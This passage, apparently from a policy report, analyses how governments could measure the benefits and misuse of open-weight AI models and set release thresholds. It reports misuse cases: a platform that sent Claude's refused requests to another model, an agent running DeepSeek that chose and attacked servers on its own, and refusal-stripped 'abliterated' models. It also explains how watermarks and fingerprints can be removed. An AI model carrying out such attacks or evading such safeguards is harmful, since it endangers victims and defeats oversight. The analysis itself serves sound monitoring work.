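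Reporting would also leave out private use, which the House committees thought most likely to be missing. If reporting added costs or exposed customers, some customers might move to private servers or hosts abroad, and measured use would fall while actual use stayed the same. A survey of companies every year or two could check for this. If closed developers reported on the same terms, governments could also estimate open models' share of total use.

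### Indicators of benefit

Spread alone does not show that a model is beneficial. Companies may use an open model because it saves them money, or because it was the default in software they installed. To weigh benefits fairly against marginal risk, a government should also measure marginal benefits, by asking what users would do if the open model did not exist.

The saving per completed task is the easiest to measure. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test in which every model uses the same agent software, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 solved 69% of the tasks at an average cost of $3.99 per task. Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41, according to 凤凰网's summary of Hugging Face's autumn report. Dividing cost by success rate gives about $5.80 per solved task for GLM-5.3 and $19.20 for Fable 5, a saving of 70%. That saving is much smaller than the thirtyfold difference in token prices might suggest. The best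 closed model solved 74%, so users who most need the hardest tasks solved would save less.

Governments could also track the use of open models in research. Between 1 January and 20 November 2026, users added 18,400 scientific datasets to Hugging Face, compared with 4,200 in the same period of 2025, and releases of scientific models rose from about 6,200 to 14,800. Hugging Face also looked at the latest papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, the three main machine learning conferences, and found that three times as many relied only on open-weight models as relied only on closed ones. Uploads are a weak measure of scientific progress, and some of those papers could have used a closed model just as well. It would be more informative to count the studies that needed the weights, as interpretability research does.

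Open models are still much weaker than closed ones at some scientific work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, while OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Most of the open models tested scored below 10%. Restricting open models would therefore do more harm to research that studies or adapts models than to research that uses them to solve hard scientific problems.

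Governments need a survey to measure the benefits of privacy and local control, because outsiders can't see the use that produces them. A government could ask hospitals, banks and public bodies whether they run an open model on confidential records. It could also count the languages neglected by commercial developers in which an adapted open model outperforms the best closed one on a test written by native speakers. It could then check whether people still use each of those open models six months after its release.

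## Finding misuse when no provider holds the logs

Figures on how widely a model has spread do not distinguish ordinary use from crime. The provider of a closed model can search its own records for crime, but nobody has such records for a model that people run on their own machines. Governments have to infer misuse of these models from the harm it causes or from traces that users leave by mistake. The sources available in 2026 show that people misuse open-weight models, but not how often or whether misuse is growing.

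### What a closed provider sees

A closed provider can store every prompt and answer, along with the account, payment details and network address behind them. It can also see how one account's requests fit together over several weeks, which matters because many requests look harmless on their own.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. One began in May, when a classifier (a program that screens requests) blocked a user who wanted help with a grant application. The applicants planned to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, to change how it spreads and evades the immune system. They appeared from the application to be civilians, but they intended to do the work at a military institute.

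Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where the company does not offer Claude. The platform's developer hid their location by routing traffic through the United States, and had set up the platform to send refused requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

These records are good evidence of what people asked for, but weak evidence of why. Anthropic said of the scientists that it could not "assert that they intended harm", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic could investigate only because the requests passed through its systems. If the scientists had run an open-weight model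 in their own laboratory, no outsider would have seen the requests.

Closed providers can't see all misuse either. The chikungunya platform used a service under which the provider does not retain prompts. In another biology case, a single account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. The conversations themselves may also not reveal a fraud. One company used Claude to play over 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human, and no single exchange revealed the deception.

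Outsiders learn only what providers choose to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose and found that usage after release and its effects were among the topics companies disclosed least about. Three of the most influential open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30 points out of 100 across all topics.

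An inference provider that hosts an open-weight model can keep the same records as a closed provider, even though the model's developer cannot see them. No provider has these records when someone runs the model privately. Anthropic found a consultant using Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform used local models on the customer's machines, so banning the consultant stopped the design work but not the surveillance. Anthropic knew about the local models only because the consultant had used Claude to build the system around them.

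### Substitutes for a provider's logs

Governments can draw on at least seven other sources. The delays below are rough, since most of these sources publish on no fixed schedule.

| Source | What enters it | Usual delay | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police and cyber-incident reports | Crimes that victims notice and report | Months, or years for court records | The model the offender used |
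| Threat-intelligence studies | Malware, exposed servers and criminal forums | Weeks to months | Careful attackers, and victims without security firms |
| Child-protection hotlines | Images that the public reports or analysts find | Up to a year for totals | Privately held images, and the generator used |
| AI incident databases | Events that reach the news | Days after the news report | Events nobody reports, and errors in the news |
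| Victim surveys | What a sample of people say happened to them | A year or more | Victims who don't know that AI was involved |
| Scans of hosted derivatives | Models that people upload publicly | Days | Private copies, and what people do with the models |
| Closed providers' abuse reports | Accounts that a provider caught and banned | Months | People who avoid monitored services |

Police reports record the harm most directly, but a fraud victim sees only the message, not the software that generated it. Unless police seize the offender's computer, they may never learn which model was involved. Bengio and colleagues write that the use of AI in scams, blackmail and intimate imagery is well documented, but that there is still limited systematic data on how common and severe these harms are.

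Child-protection hotlines have some of the best counts of misuse because the illegal image is itself the evidence. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that tracks sexual abuse images of children, assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated still images in the first half of 2026. That was 40% more than in all of 2025, when the total was just over 4,500, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). The monthly average was about 2.8 times as high.

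*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse material reached record high in 2025* (Henrys, 2026) gives the foundation's 2025 total as 8,029, but that figure includes videos. Comparing it with the 6,310 still images would show a fall of about 21% and hide the increase. Neither count shows which models offenders used. Other evidence links open image generators to this crime, but a government could not determine from the hotline figures alone whether a particular release had made it worse.

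Victims report some cases that hotline analysts never find. Report Remove, a British service that helps children block intimate images of themselves, had received 420 reports in 2026 of images that children believed someone had faked or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025. IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* calls this imagery "suspected AI, or otherwise manipulated", so some of it may come from ordinary editing software. The figures also cover only children who knew about the service and were willing to use it. A survey of a random sample of children could estimate how many more are affected, though it would have to protect those children from further distress.

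Incident databases collect cases from many countries, but they can repeat mistakes from their sources and add new ones. The OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, describes a hacker who used DeepSeek to "autonomously scan, exploit, and compromise" systems. The original investigation found that all the AI's autonomous attacks failed and that the hacker made the successful break-ins manually. A government that used such entries to count AI-caused breaches would wrongly include this one.

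Scans of hosting platforms are much faster. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes a scan by malspark of all 3.27 million public model repositories on the platform. It found five "uncensored" models that would infect their users' computers. In two of them, an update on 26 November activated malware that was already in the file, and malspark reported it the next day. A scan a week earlier would have had to detect the malware while it was still inactive. People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times. Malspark's headline described this as "2400+ victims", but a download does not show that anyone ran the model.

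Those models harmed their users. To find models that help people harm others, a scan can look for derivatives whose makers have removed the refusals. The usual technique is called abliteration, and a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face returns over 8,000 models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Such models are therefore easy to get, but the count is weak evidence of crime, because people also want them to write fiction, do security research or avoid needless refusals.

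Closed providers' abuse reports show what people try to do with AI on monitored services. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Tse and colleagues propose using such data as a proxy for misuse of open models, but it is a better guide to the kinds of misuse than to the amount. When a provider refuses more requests, some users switch to other models, as the chikungunya platform's fallback shows. Abuse could therefore fall in the closed provider's data because it has moved to models that nobody monitors.

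### Cases in which investigators named the model

The best-documented case comes from Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. A Chinese-speaking hacker ran DeepSeek inside Hermes Agent, open-source software that lets a model operate a computer, and sent it instructions through Telegram. In a session on 7 May 2026, the model downloaded a published exploit for the program Langflow and found 84 Langflow installations on the internet. Only one had the vulnerable version, and its settings blocked the attack. The model then switched to n8n, a more widely used program, and found three vulnerable installations, but failed again because their forms required a login.

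The hacker had more success in separate manual operations, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 stresses that the autonomous attacks failed only narrowly and that the model did in minutes what would have taken hundreds of hours by hand. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against such attacks and so has an interest in emphasising the threat, but the session logs record the model choosing new targets without further instructions.

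Unit 42 could read those logs because Hermes Agent started a file server in the hacker's home directory, which accidentally exposed the tools, target lists and full session records to anyone who looked. The logs are therefore very strong evidence that the hacker used DeepSeek. But the configuration files show that the hacker reached the model through DeepSeek's own API. This is the best-documented misuse of an open-weight model, but a provider could have held the logs, so it isn't direct evidence about models that people run privately.

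The hacker had also tried OpenAI's coding tool, and OpenAI's response shows what a provider can do with its records. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that, before the researchers contacted it, it had disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign.

The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 has linked DeepSeek to attacks by groups affiliated with the Chinese government. It obtained scripts and logs showing hackers using the model, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. Grimfengxi used it to write exploits, and Teleboyi used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. For a third group, Huapi, which attacked a Taiwanese company's email system, TeamT5 said only that the model was Chinese and probably DeepSeek. These identifications are plausible, but outsiders would need to see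 the logs to check them.

TeamT5 also said that these groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI. This is weaker evidence of what open models add, because the groups might have grown for other reasons or TeamT5 might have become better at spotting them. To attribute the increase to DeepSeek, a researcher would have to compare these groups with similar ones that did not adopt AI, or show that the tasks the model took over had previously limited the number of attacks.

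An attribution therefore has to establish which model someone used, how they ran it, and whether it contributed to the harm. Unit 42 established all three for the autonomous session, and found that the model contributed to no actual breaches. In the Mali case, Anthropic established that local models were part of a working surveillance system but did not name them. The models were probably open-weight, because customers can rarely run any other kind on their own machines.

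Exposed servers also give a skewed picture of attackers. The security firm CyCraft investigated a Chinese seller of hacking software whose staff used ChatGPT, and found its evidence on a public drive containing thousands of screenshots. People who leave files exposed like this may be less skilled than other attackers and less likely to run their own model.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output. In one common design for text, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half before each word, and the software that picks the word slightly favours one half. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count how many of the words come from the favoured half. For a text of n words, of which G are from that half, the test is

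z = (G − n/2) / √(n/4)

In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 would come from the favoured half. If 130 do, z is 4.2, a score that fewer than one in 50,000 ordinary texts would reach by chance. This is strong evidence when an agency is checking a single suspicious document, but if it screened a million emails this way, it could still expect more than ten false matches.

A match would prove at most that the text came from a model with that watermark. It would not identify who wrote the prompt, since anyone can download the model, and it would not show that the text caused any harm. Many harmful uses also leave no text to test. For example, an attacker who asks a model which server to attack may never share its answer.

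Keeping the pattern in place is harder. A closed provider adds it on its own servers as the model writes, but someone who runs an open-weight model chooses the software that picks the words and can use a version without the watermark. A developer can train the model itself to produce the pattern, but Tse and colleagues note that users can remove it by fine-tuning the model or editing its weights. Paraphrasing the text also weakens the pattern. If the count falls from 130 words to 106, more than a fifth of ordinary texts would score at least as high, making the test useless.

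A fingerprint identifies the model itself. The developer trains the model to give an odd, specific answer to a secret question, and can later ask a suspicious service that question. Investigators who have a model's weights can also compare them with those of known models to find out which one it was derived from. Either method could show that a fraud service runs on a particular release, or that a model on a seized computer descends from one. The House investigators could have used such a test to check what Composer 2 was built on without relying on the company's word.

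But investigators need access to the suspect model, which a phishing email doesn't provide. Further training can erase the secret answer, and a filter can block it. Merging models makes descent harder to define, because the result has several parents. Someone can also train a new model on the old one's answers, which copies its abilities but not its weights.

Tse and colleagues think that users can defeat these methods with some effort, but that the methods still make anonymous misuse harder. That seems right for lazy or unskilled offenders. But the offenders that governments worry about most are the most likely to remove the marks, which biases monitoring. If an agency finds watermarks in 5% of fraudulent messages, it learns that at least about 5% came from marked models, but very little about where the rest came from.

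### How a flat count hides a doubling

Every source in the table records only some of the incidents that happen. If N is the number of incidents and p the share that a source detects, the expected number of reports is

R = N × p

Suppose 100 incidents happen in the first year and the authorities detect 40% of them, so they receive 40 reports. In the second year, 200 incidents happen but the authorities detect only 20%, perhaps because more offenders have moved from monitored services to their own machines. The authorities again receive 40 reports, even though the number of incidents has doubled.

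| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Share detected | 40% | 20% |
| Reports | 40 | 40 |
| Share of reports that name the model | 25% | 10% |
| Reports that name the model | 10 | 4 |

The last two rows show a problem specific to release policy. If investigators can name the model in a quarter of reports at first and in a tenth later, the number of attributed cases falls from 10 to 4. An official who tracked only attributed cases would conclude that misuse had dropped by 60%.

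A fall in detection is a realistic worry. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. Reports can also double while the number of incidents stays the same, if a hotline hires more analysts or a news story prompts more victims to come forward. The rise in reported AI-generated abuse images is probably too large for such changes to explain fully, but nobody can say how much they explain without knowing how the search for images changed.

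Small counts add random error. Even if the detection rate never changed, 40 reports in each of two years would be consistent with anything from a fall in misuse of about a third to a rise of about a half. To notice a 20% increase, a government needs several hundred reports a year or more years of data.

### Estimating what the reports leave out

To compare one year with the next, an agency needs to collect reports in the same way from the same kinds of places. It could recruit a fixed panel of, say, 500 companies, hospitals and schools, and ask each to report every quarter, even if it has no incidents to report. Otherwise the agency can't tell whether an organisation looked and found nothing or just didn't fill in the form. As members leave, the agency has to replace them with similar organisations and publish results with and without the newcomers.

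Governments can estimate the detection rate by comparing two overlapping lists of incidents. Suppose that in the first year the police know of 40 incidents, insurers know of 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The police have found 20 of the insurers' 50, or 40%. If the insurers' cases are typical, the police have also found about 40% of all incidents, so the total is about 40 / 0.4 = 100. In the second year the police and insurers again know of 40 and 50 incidents, but only 10 appear on both lists. The police rate is now 10 out of 50, or 20%, so the estimated total doubles to 40 / 0.2 = 200, an increase that neither list shows on its own.

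The method, which ecologists also use to count fish, assumes that appearing on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. But a large company may both claim on its insurance and call the police, while a small one does neither. The overlap is then too large and the estimate of the total too low. Lawyers may advise victims not to report incidents. The agency also has to recognise when two records describe the same event. Surveying victims about whether they reported what happened can provide a check.

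Incident forms also need a standard field for the model. The field should record the model's name and version; whether the offender used the developer's service, another host or a private machine; the evidence used to identify the model; and whether the model contributed to the harm. For Unit 42's autonomous session, the entry would be "DeepSeek, developer's API, session logs, attempted attacks that failed." The OECD's summary credited the AI with successful break-ins, an error that this entry would probably have prevented.

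"Unknown" has to be a separate answer from "no AI involved". Suppose investigators assign 6 of 40 AI-related reports to open models and 10 to closed ones, and cannot identify the model in the other 24. The open share is then between 15% and 75%. An official who dropped the unknown cases would report 38% and hide that uncertainty. Investigators should be able to answer "unknown" without penalty, because otherwise they will guess the most famous model.

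### Low risk or poor visibility

There are few publicly confirmed cases in which an open-weight language model made a serious difference to an attack. Some people take this as evidence that marginal risk is low, because open models have been available for years and victims and security firms would have noticed if the models had greatly increased harm. Others reply that the records needed to identify the model used in an attack do not exist, so the lack of confirmed cases shows only that misuse is hard to detect.

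The scarcity of identified cases can be evidence that misuse is rare, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often investigators can identify the model involved, and nobody has measured that rate. Suppose that open models contributed to 100 serious incidents in a year. If investigators had a 2% chance of identifying the model in each incident, there would still be a 13% chance that they identified none (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13). If they had a 20% chance in each incident, the chance of identifying none would be practically zero.

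An agency could measure how much open-model misuse goes undetected by investigating a random sample of incidents far more thoroughly than usual. It might pay for full forensic work on 200 serious intrusions, including any attacker's server that police can seize. If open models turn up in only one or two, such misuse is rare, whereas 40 would mean that earlier investigators were missing it. Many investigations would still be inconclusive, so the agency would have to publish that share too.

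Surveying a stable panel of victims over time would also help. When a closed provider tightens its safeguards, its count of banned accounts may fall. If the panel reports less harm over the same period, some offenders have probably given up. If it reports the same amount, they have probably moved to other tools. The agency could also watch the panel after the release of an unusually capable open model, comparing the kinds of crime the model helps with against those it doesn't. Finding no change would favour the low-risk view, provided that the panel is large enough to detect a change and the agency waits long enough for criminals to adopt the model.

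Finding more open-model use would not settle the dispute about marginal risk. The hacker in Unit 42's case used DeepSeek extensively but still got all the results by hand, with methods that predate the model. A better test is whether attackers who use open models succeed more often, work faster or choose victims they would previously have left alone. Exposed servers can supply some of the evidence for this test, because they sometimes contain records of a hacker's work with and without a model.

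The answer is likely to differ between harms. Sexual images of children are visible, the counts are rising and few people would call the harm rare, but it is uncertain how much another release would add. A biological attack would be so rare that years without one are compatible with both a negligible risk and a serious one, and better incident reporting will not change that. Anthropic's records show scientists pursuing worrying research years before any weapon could exist, if one ever does. When people do the same work with an open-weight model on their own machines, the nearest equivalents to those records are laboratory inspections, orders for DNA and other materials, and reports from colleagues.

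## Turning indicators into thresholds

To connect test scores, download counts and crime reports to a decision, a government has to choose in advance which values would lead it to review or change its policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and puts whoever exceeds it under closer scrutiny. Such a rule is easy to apply, but the value is hard to choose because the indicators are uncertain and setting it too high or too low can do serious harm.

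### NTIA's weapon example

In the appendix to its 2024 report, NTIA worked through one "risk case" from the portfolio it wanted the government to keep. In this case, AI models let more people make a weapon, and in smaller teams, which makes a malicious person inside the country more likely to make and use one. NTIA did not name the weapon, and it excluded the separate risk that skilled scientists use AI to invent new ones.

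The case has two indicators with four levels each. One is the expertise a person needs to make the weapon with the model's help: a specialised doctorate; a master's degree; a bachelor's degree or a serious hobby; or only what an average adult knows. The other is how easily that person can get the materials: from a specialty supplier under heavy regulation, such as licences for buyers and sellers; from one under light regulation, such as purchase tracking; from one that faces no legal restrictions but still asks for paperwork; or from a local shop.

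The grid below lists the responses the responsible agency could consider for each combination of levels. "Models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models of specific classes, "materials" means restricting specific materials, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on customers who fine-tune closed models with, for example, biological or chemical data.

| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's or hobbyist | Master's | Doctorate |
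|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialty supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
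| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Suppose experts try to misuse the leading open and closed models and conclude that someone with a specialised master's degree could make a particular weapon. They also find that a specialty supplier sells the materials without legal restrictions. NTIA works through this case and says the government should consider restricting either specific classes of models or specific materials, though the agency may still recommend neither.

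Restricting models appears in 11 of the 16 cells, but never where only people with doctorates could make the weapon. The more people a model enables, the stronger the case for restricting it. Where the materials are already heavily regulated, NTIA lists no further limits on them, so models are the only thing left to restrict. Some cells are harder to explain. For example, the bottom row does not include controls on fine-tuning, although they would still make it harder for an average adult to get help.

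The grid also shows that a risk can cross a threshold even when no model has changed. If the government loosened the rules for a supplier from heavy to light, the master's cell would move from "do nothing" to "models or materials", and an agency that watched only AI releases would miss the change.

### What the grid leaves out

NTIA presented the grid to illustrate the process and left real thresholds to subject-matter experts, who would have to add a good deal before anyone could use the grid.

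The grid's largest omission is probability. It depends on who "can" make a weapon, but people succeed at difficult tasks only some of the time. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, about 5% of those who had language models completed the core tasks. One agency could read this as "average adults can do it" and another as "average adults can't", and they would choose different columns. A usable threshold would specify a success rate and a time limit, such as one in ten hobbyists succeeding within three months. It would also need a comparison with people who have no model, since a chemist with a doctorate may not need a model's help. NTIA wanted experts to consider how much help the model adds, but the grid doesn't include their assessment.

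Measurement error matters most near the boundaries. With heavily regulated materials, the recommendation is "models" if the necessary education is a bachelor's degree and "do nothing" if it is a master's, so experts who misjudge the education by one level would reverse it. A threshold based on the lag has the same problem. Suppose a government has promised a review when an open model comes within six months of the frontier. DeepSeek put its V4 Pro model about three to six months behind, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’*, whereas the US government's CAISI put it about eight months behind. The government would have to review its policy if it used DeepSeek's estimate, but not if it used CAISI's. Governments that set a threshold therefore have to specify how the lag or education level will be measured and by whom, as well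 as the value.

The grid also has no dates. If a closed model lets master's graduates make the weapon today and open models trail by six months at such tasks, the government has six months to prepare, but it has no time if an open model already lets them do so. Both situations fall in the same cell, although restricting weights can prevent the release only in the first.

NTIA wanted benefits to count when the government sets thresholds, but the grid leaves them out, so a model that thousands of hospitals use gets the same result as one that nobody uses. NTIA also did not name a decision-maker. It referred to the agency responsible for the risk and told readers to defer to agencies that already monitor AI in their own fields. A weapon made from commercial chemicals could fall under several agencies, and each could reasonably wait for another to act.

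### Why size and training compute go out of date

A threshold based on something easy to count, such as a model's size, avoids the need for expert judgement but can become outdated as small models improve. Executive Order 14110 used model size, but a small Llama 3 model soon outperformed a much larger predecessor on several tests, and small models have kept improving since. *DeepSeek V4 and the April 2026 Open-Source Pile-On* (2026), a company blog post from Context Studios, reports that a Qwen 3.6 model with 27 billion parameters beat models with 397 billion at programming tasks. This claim would need independent testing before a government relied on it.

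The larger models in that comparison were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so it is unclear how to count their size. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion for each token, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. Some of the most sensitive models are small by any count. NTIA noted that some tools for designing biological molecules have only hundreds of millions of parameters, and that a personal computer can make a deepfake video.

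Most AI thresholds in law have used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and the EU's AI Act has one of 10^25. Under the EU rule, a general-purpose model above the threshold counts as having "high-impact capabilities" unless its provider shows otherwise. The provider must notify the EU within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

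Compute has an advantage that few other indicators share, which is that developers know it before they release a model. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, also point out that outsiders can check it without seeing a company's secrets and that it tracks cost, so small developers escape the burden. But compute predicts capability less well every year because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less of it. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a capability takes C operations today and the annual factor is g, then after t years it takes

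C(t) = C / g^t

A capability that today requires ten times the threshold would fall below it in about two years if g is 3, and in less than seven months if g is 60. To keep the threshold tied to the same capability, an agency would have to keep lowering it without knowing how fast to do so.

DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much a compute threshold can miss. DeepSeek trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter per token:

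6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP

This estimate is just below the EU's threshold and less than a tenth of the old American one. Training on 34 trillion tokens would reach the EU threshold, and the estimate excludes everything DeepSeek did after the initial training, so outsiders can't tell whether the model exceeds it. Yet CAISI rated the model close to GPT-5 in overall ability. A government that reviewed only models above 10^26 FLOP would probably not have reviewed one of the strongest open models of 2026.

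Open models are especially likely to fall below such a threshold because many of their developers have little compute and have learned to use it efficiently. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that in one year Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Z.ai's GLM models have since been among the most capable open models at hacking.

Fixed thresholds also come to cover too many models over time. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI's Grok-3 was the first notable model to use over 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025. If trends continue, there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030, many of them well behind the frontier by then. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) therefore says the 10^26 threshold should rise over time so that it covers only a few systems.

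A regulator should raise the threshold if it wants to examine the most advanced models, and lower it if it wants to know when anyone can download a particular dangerous ability. Erben and colleagues recommend the first use, aiming at the top 10 to 20 models. Release policy is mostly about the second, since an ability to make weapons remains dangerous even after more advanced models appear. *The Closing Window* adds that if a dangerous model could one day be trained on a single consumer chip, governing by compute would probably become infeasible.

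Compute used after training makes training compute even less informative. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that no existing compute threshold attaches an obligation to inference, the computing a model uses when it answers. In AISI's network attack tests, models got further with every increase in inference compute. *Beyond Training* concludes that training compute is still useful for initially screening models but can't be used to govern what happens afterwards. For open models, even the initial screening needs a second method, such as testing any release that scores near the top of a capability index, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

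### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.AI published a framework in which Tse and colleagues replace single numbers with a broader judgement across four dimensions. Deployment environment is where people run the model and under what oversight. Threat source is whoever or whatever could cause harm with it, including careless users and criminals. Enabling capability is what the model can do that makes the harm possible. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through faster software repairs or checks on DNA orders. A model crosses the threshold when the danger from the first three exceeds what society can absorb.

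A release falls into one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even after people have modified the model, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with precautions, so the developer restricts the release or widens access in stages. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, only defences outside the model can reduce the risk.

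Tse and colleagues argue that each danger threshold should be set at a lower level of capability for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a closed provider can prevent some harm by refusing requests and banning accounts. Suppose these controls stop 80% of harmful uses. If harm is proportional to how much the model helps attackers, an open model that gives a fifth as much help would cause as much harm as the closed one. If the controls stop only 20%, the open model would have to give four-fifths as much help to cause the same harm. How far to lower the threshold therefore depends on how well closed providers' controls work, which testers can measure. Tse and colleagues concede that these controls are weaker in practice than in principle.

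The argument applies to a model tested as its developer released it. If a government tests a version modified to be as dangerous as possible, the result already includes part of the difference between open and closed models. In the *CyberFactory* experiment, further training raised Qwen 3.5's score from about 30% to 58%. If the threshold for closed models were 50%, a government could test the modified Qwen against 50%, or the original against a lower threshold. Testing the modified version against that lower threshold would count the effect of the training twice. Some reduction in the threshold for the modified version would still make sense, since nobody can ban the users of an open model.

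Resilience is harder to account for because, as Tse and colleagues write, the same model can be above the threshold in one society and below it in another. A developer can't release open weights only to resilient societies, because people everywhere can download them. It would have to decide whose resilience counts, and the framework leaves this open. A national government can at least assess its own country's resilience, but its decision will also affect other countries.

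The framework's main weakness for governments is that it has no numerical cut-offs. Tse and colleagues recommend a holistic judgement rather than a separate test for each dimension, so two competent reviewers could put the same model in different zones. They present Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, in which security partners examined the model before the public could download it. They do not say which zone it was in. Other testers later found that GLM-5.3 refused none of their offensive hacking tasks.

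Z.AI sells access to the GLM models and publishes their weights, so it has an interest in flexible rules. But its framework is stricter than many supporters of open models would like, which makes its central argument more credible. The framework is written for developers deciding on their own releases, while a government has to apply the same rule to companies that disagree with that rule.

Risk frameworks often lack numeric thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models asks companies to set "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). But *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major regulatory framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, observe that one company can publish a model that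 another would consider too dangerous to release. Shared dimensions won't change that without agreement on the threshold values.

### False alarms and misses

No threshold separates dangerous releases from harmless ones perfectly. Suppose 10% of strong open models are dangerous enough to justify a response. A test raises the alarm for 90% of the dangerous ones (its sensitivity) and for 20% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). Out of 1,000 releases, 90 of the 100 dangerous ones trigger an alarm, and so do 180 of the 900 harmless ones. So 90 of the 270 alarms, or one in three, are correct, even though the test sounds fairly accurate.

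If a response costs K and averts harm worth B when the alarm is true, it pays off on average only if

B / 3 > K

so it must avert more than three times its cost. A week of extra testing easily meets this condition if the feared harm is serious. A ban on a model that thousands of companies use may not. The multiple changes a great deal with the share of releases that are dangerous:

| Share of releases that are dangerous | Chance that an alarm is right | Harm a response must avert |
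|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | Over 23 times its cost |
| 10% | 33% | Over 3 times its cost |
| 30% | 66% | Over 1.5 times its cost |

Nobody knows this share for open-weight models, and it probably rises as they improve. An agency should state the share it assumes. Otherwise, two agencies that get the same alarm from the same test could disagree without knowing why.

The agency can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher score before it raises the alarm. Suppose this lowers the false-alarm rate from 20% to 5% and the sensitivity from 90% to 60%. Out of the same 1,000 releases, false alarms fall from 180 to 45, but missed dangerous models rise from 10 to 40. The agency avoids 135 false alarms but misses 30 more dangerous models, so the stricter test is better only if a miss does less than 4.5 times as much harm as a false alarm.

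For open weights, the more sensitive test is usually better, because a government can lift a mistaken restriction but can't recall a released model. The difference between these two errors is easy to exaggerate, though. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restrictions without other safeguards can push people towards models that are less visible and harder to govern. A false alarm would then sacrifice the benefits of release and make later misuse harder to find. Repeated false alarms could also lead officials to ignore a true one.

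### Triggers for action and triggers for review

An automatic trigger requires a particular response as soon as an indicator crosses its threshold, while a review trigger only requires somebody to examine the evidence. NTIA chose a review trigger, writing that the government should "consider intervening" when indicators meet their thresholds. The EU rule combines the two, because a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP automatically gets the stricter classification, but its provider can contest it.

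Automatic triggers are predictable and hard to lobby against, but any measurement error feeds directly into policy. Review triggers let officials weigh benefits and catch mistakes, but an official who dislikes the result can commission another study. Only one alarm in three is right in the example, so it makes sense to respond automatically with low-burden, reversible measures and to review before doing anything more burdensome. Crossing the threshold might automatically start further tests, while a ban would need a decision by a named official.

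Further tests can make an alarm much more reliable. If a second test has the same accuracy and makes independent errors, both tests will flag 81 dangerous models and 36 harmless ones. About 69% of the models flagged by both are then dangerous, and a response need only avert harm worth about 1.4 times its cost. But requiring both tests to flag a model means missing 19 dangerous models instead of 10. The gain also depends on the errors being independent. If both tests overrate a model because it has memorised the same public exercises, their agreement will make officials more confident but no more accurate.

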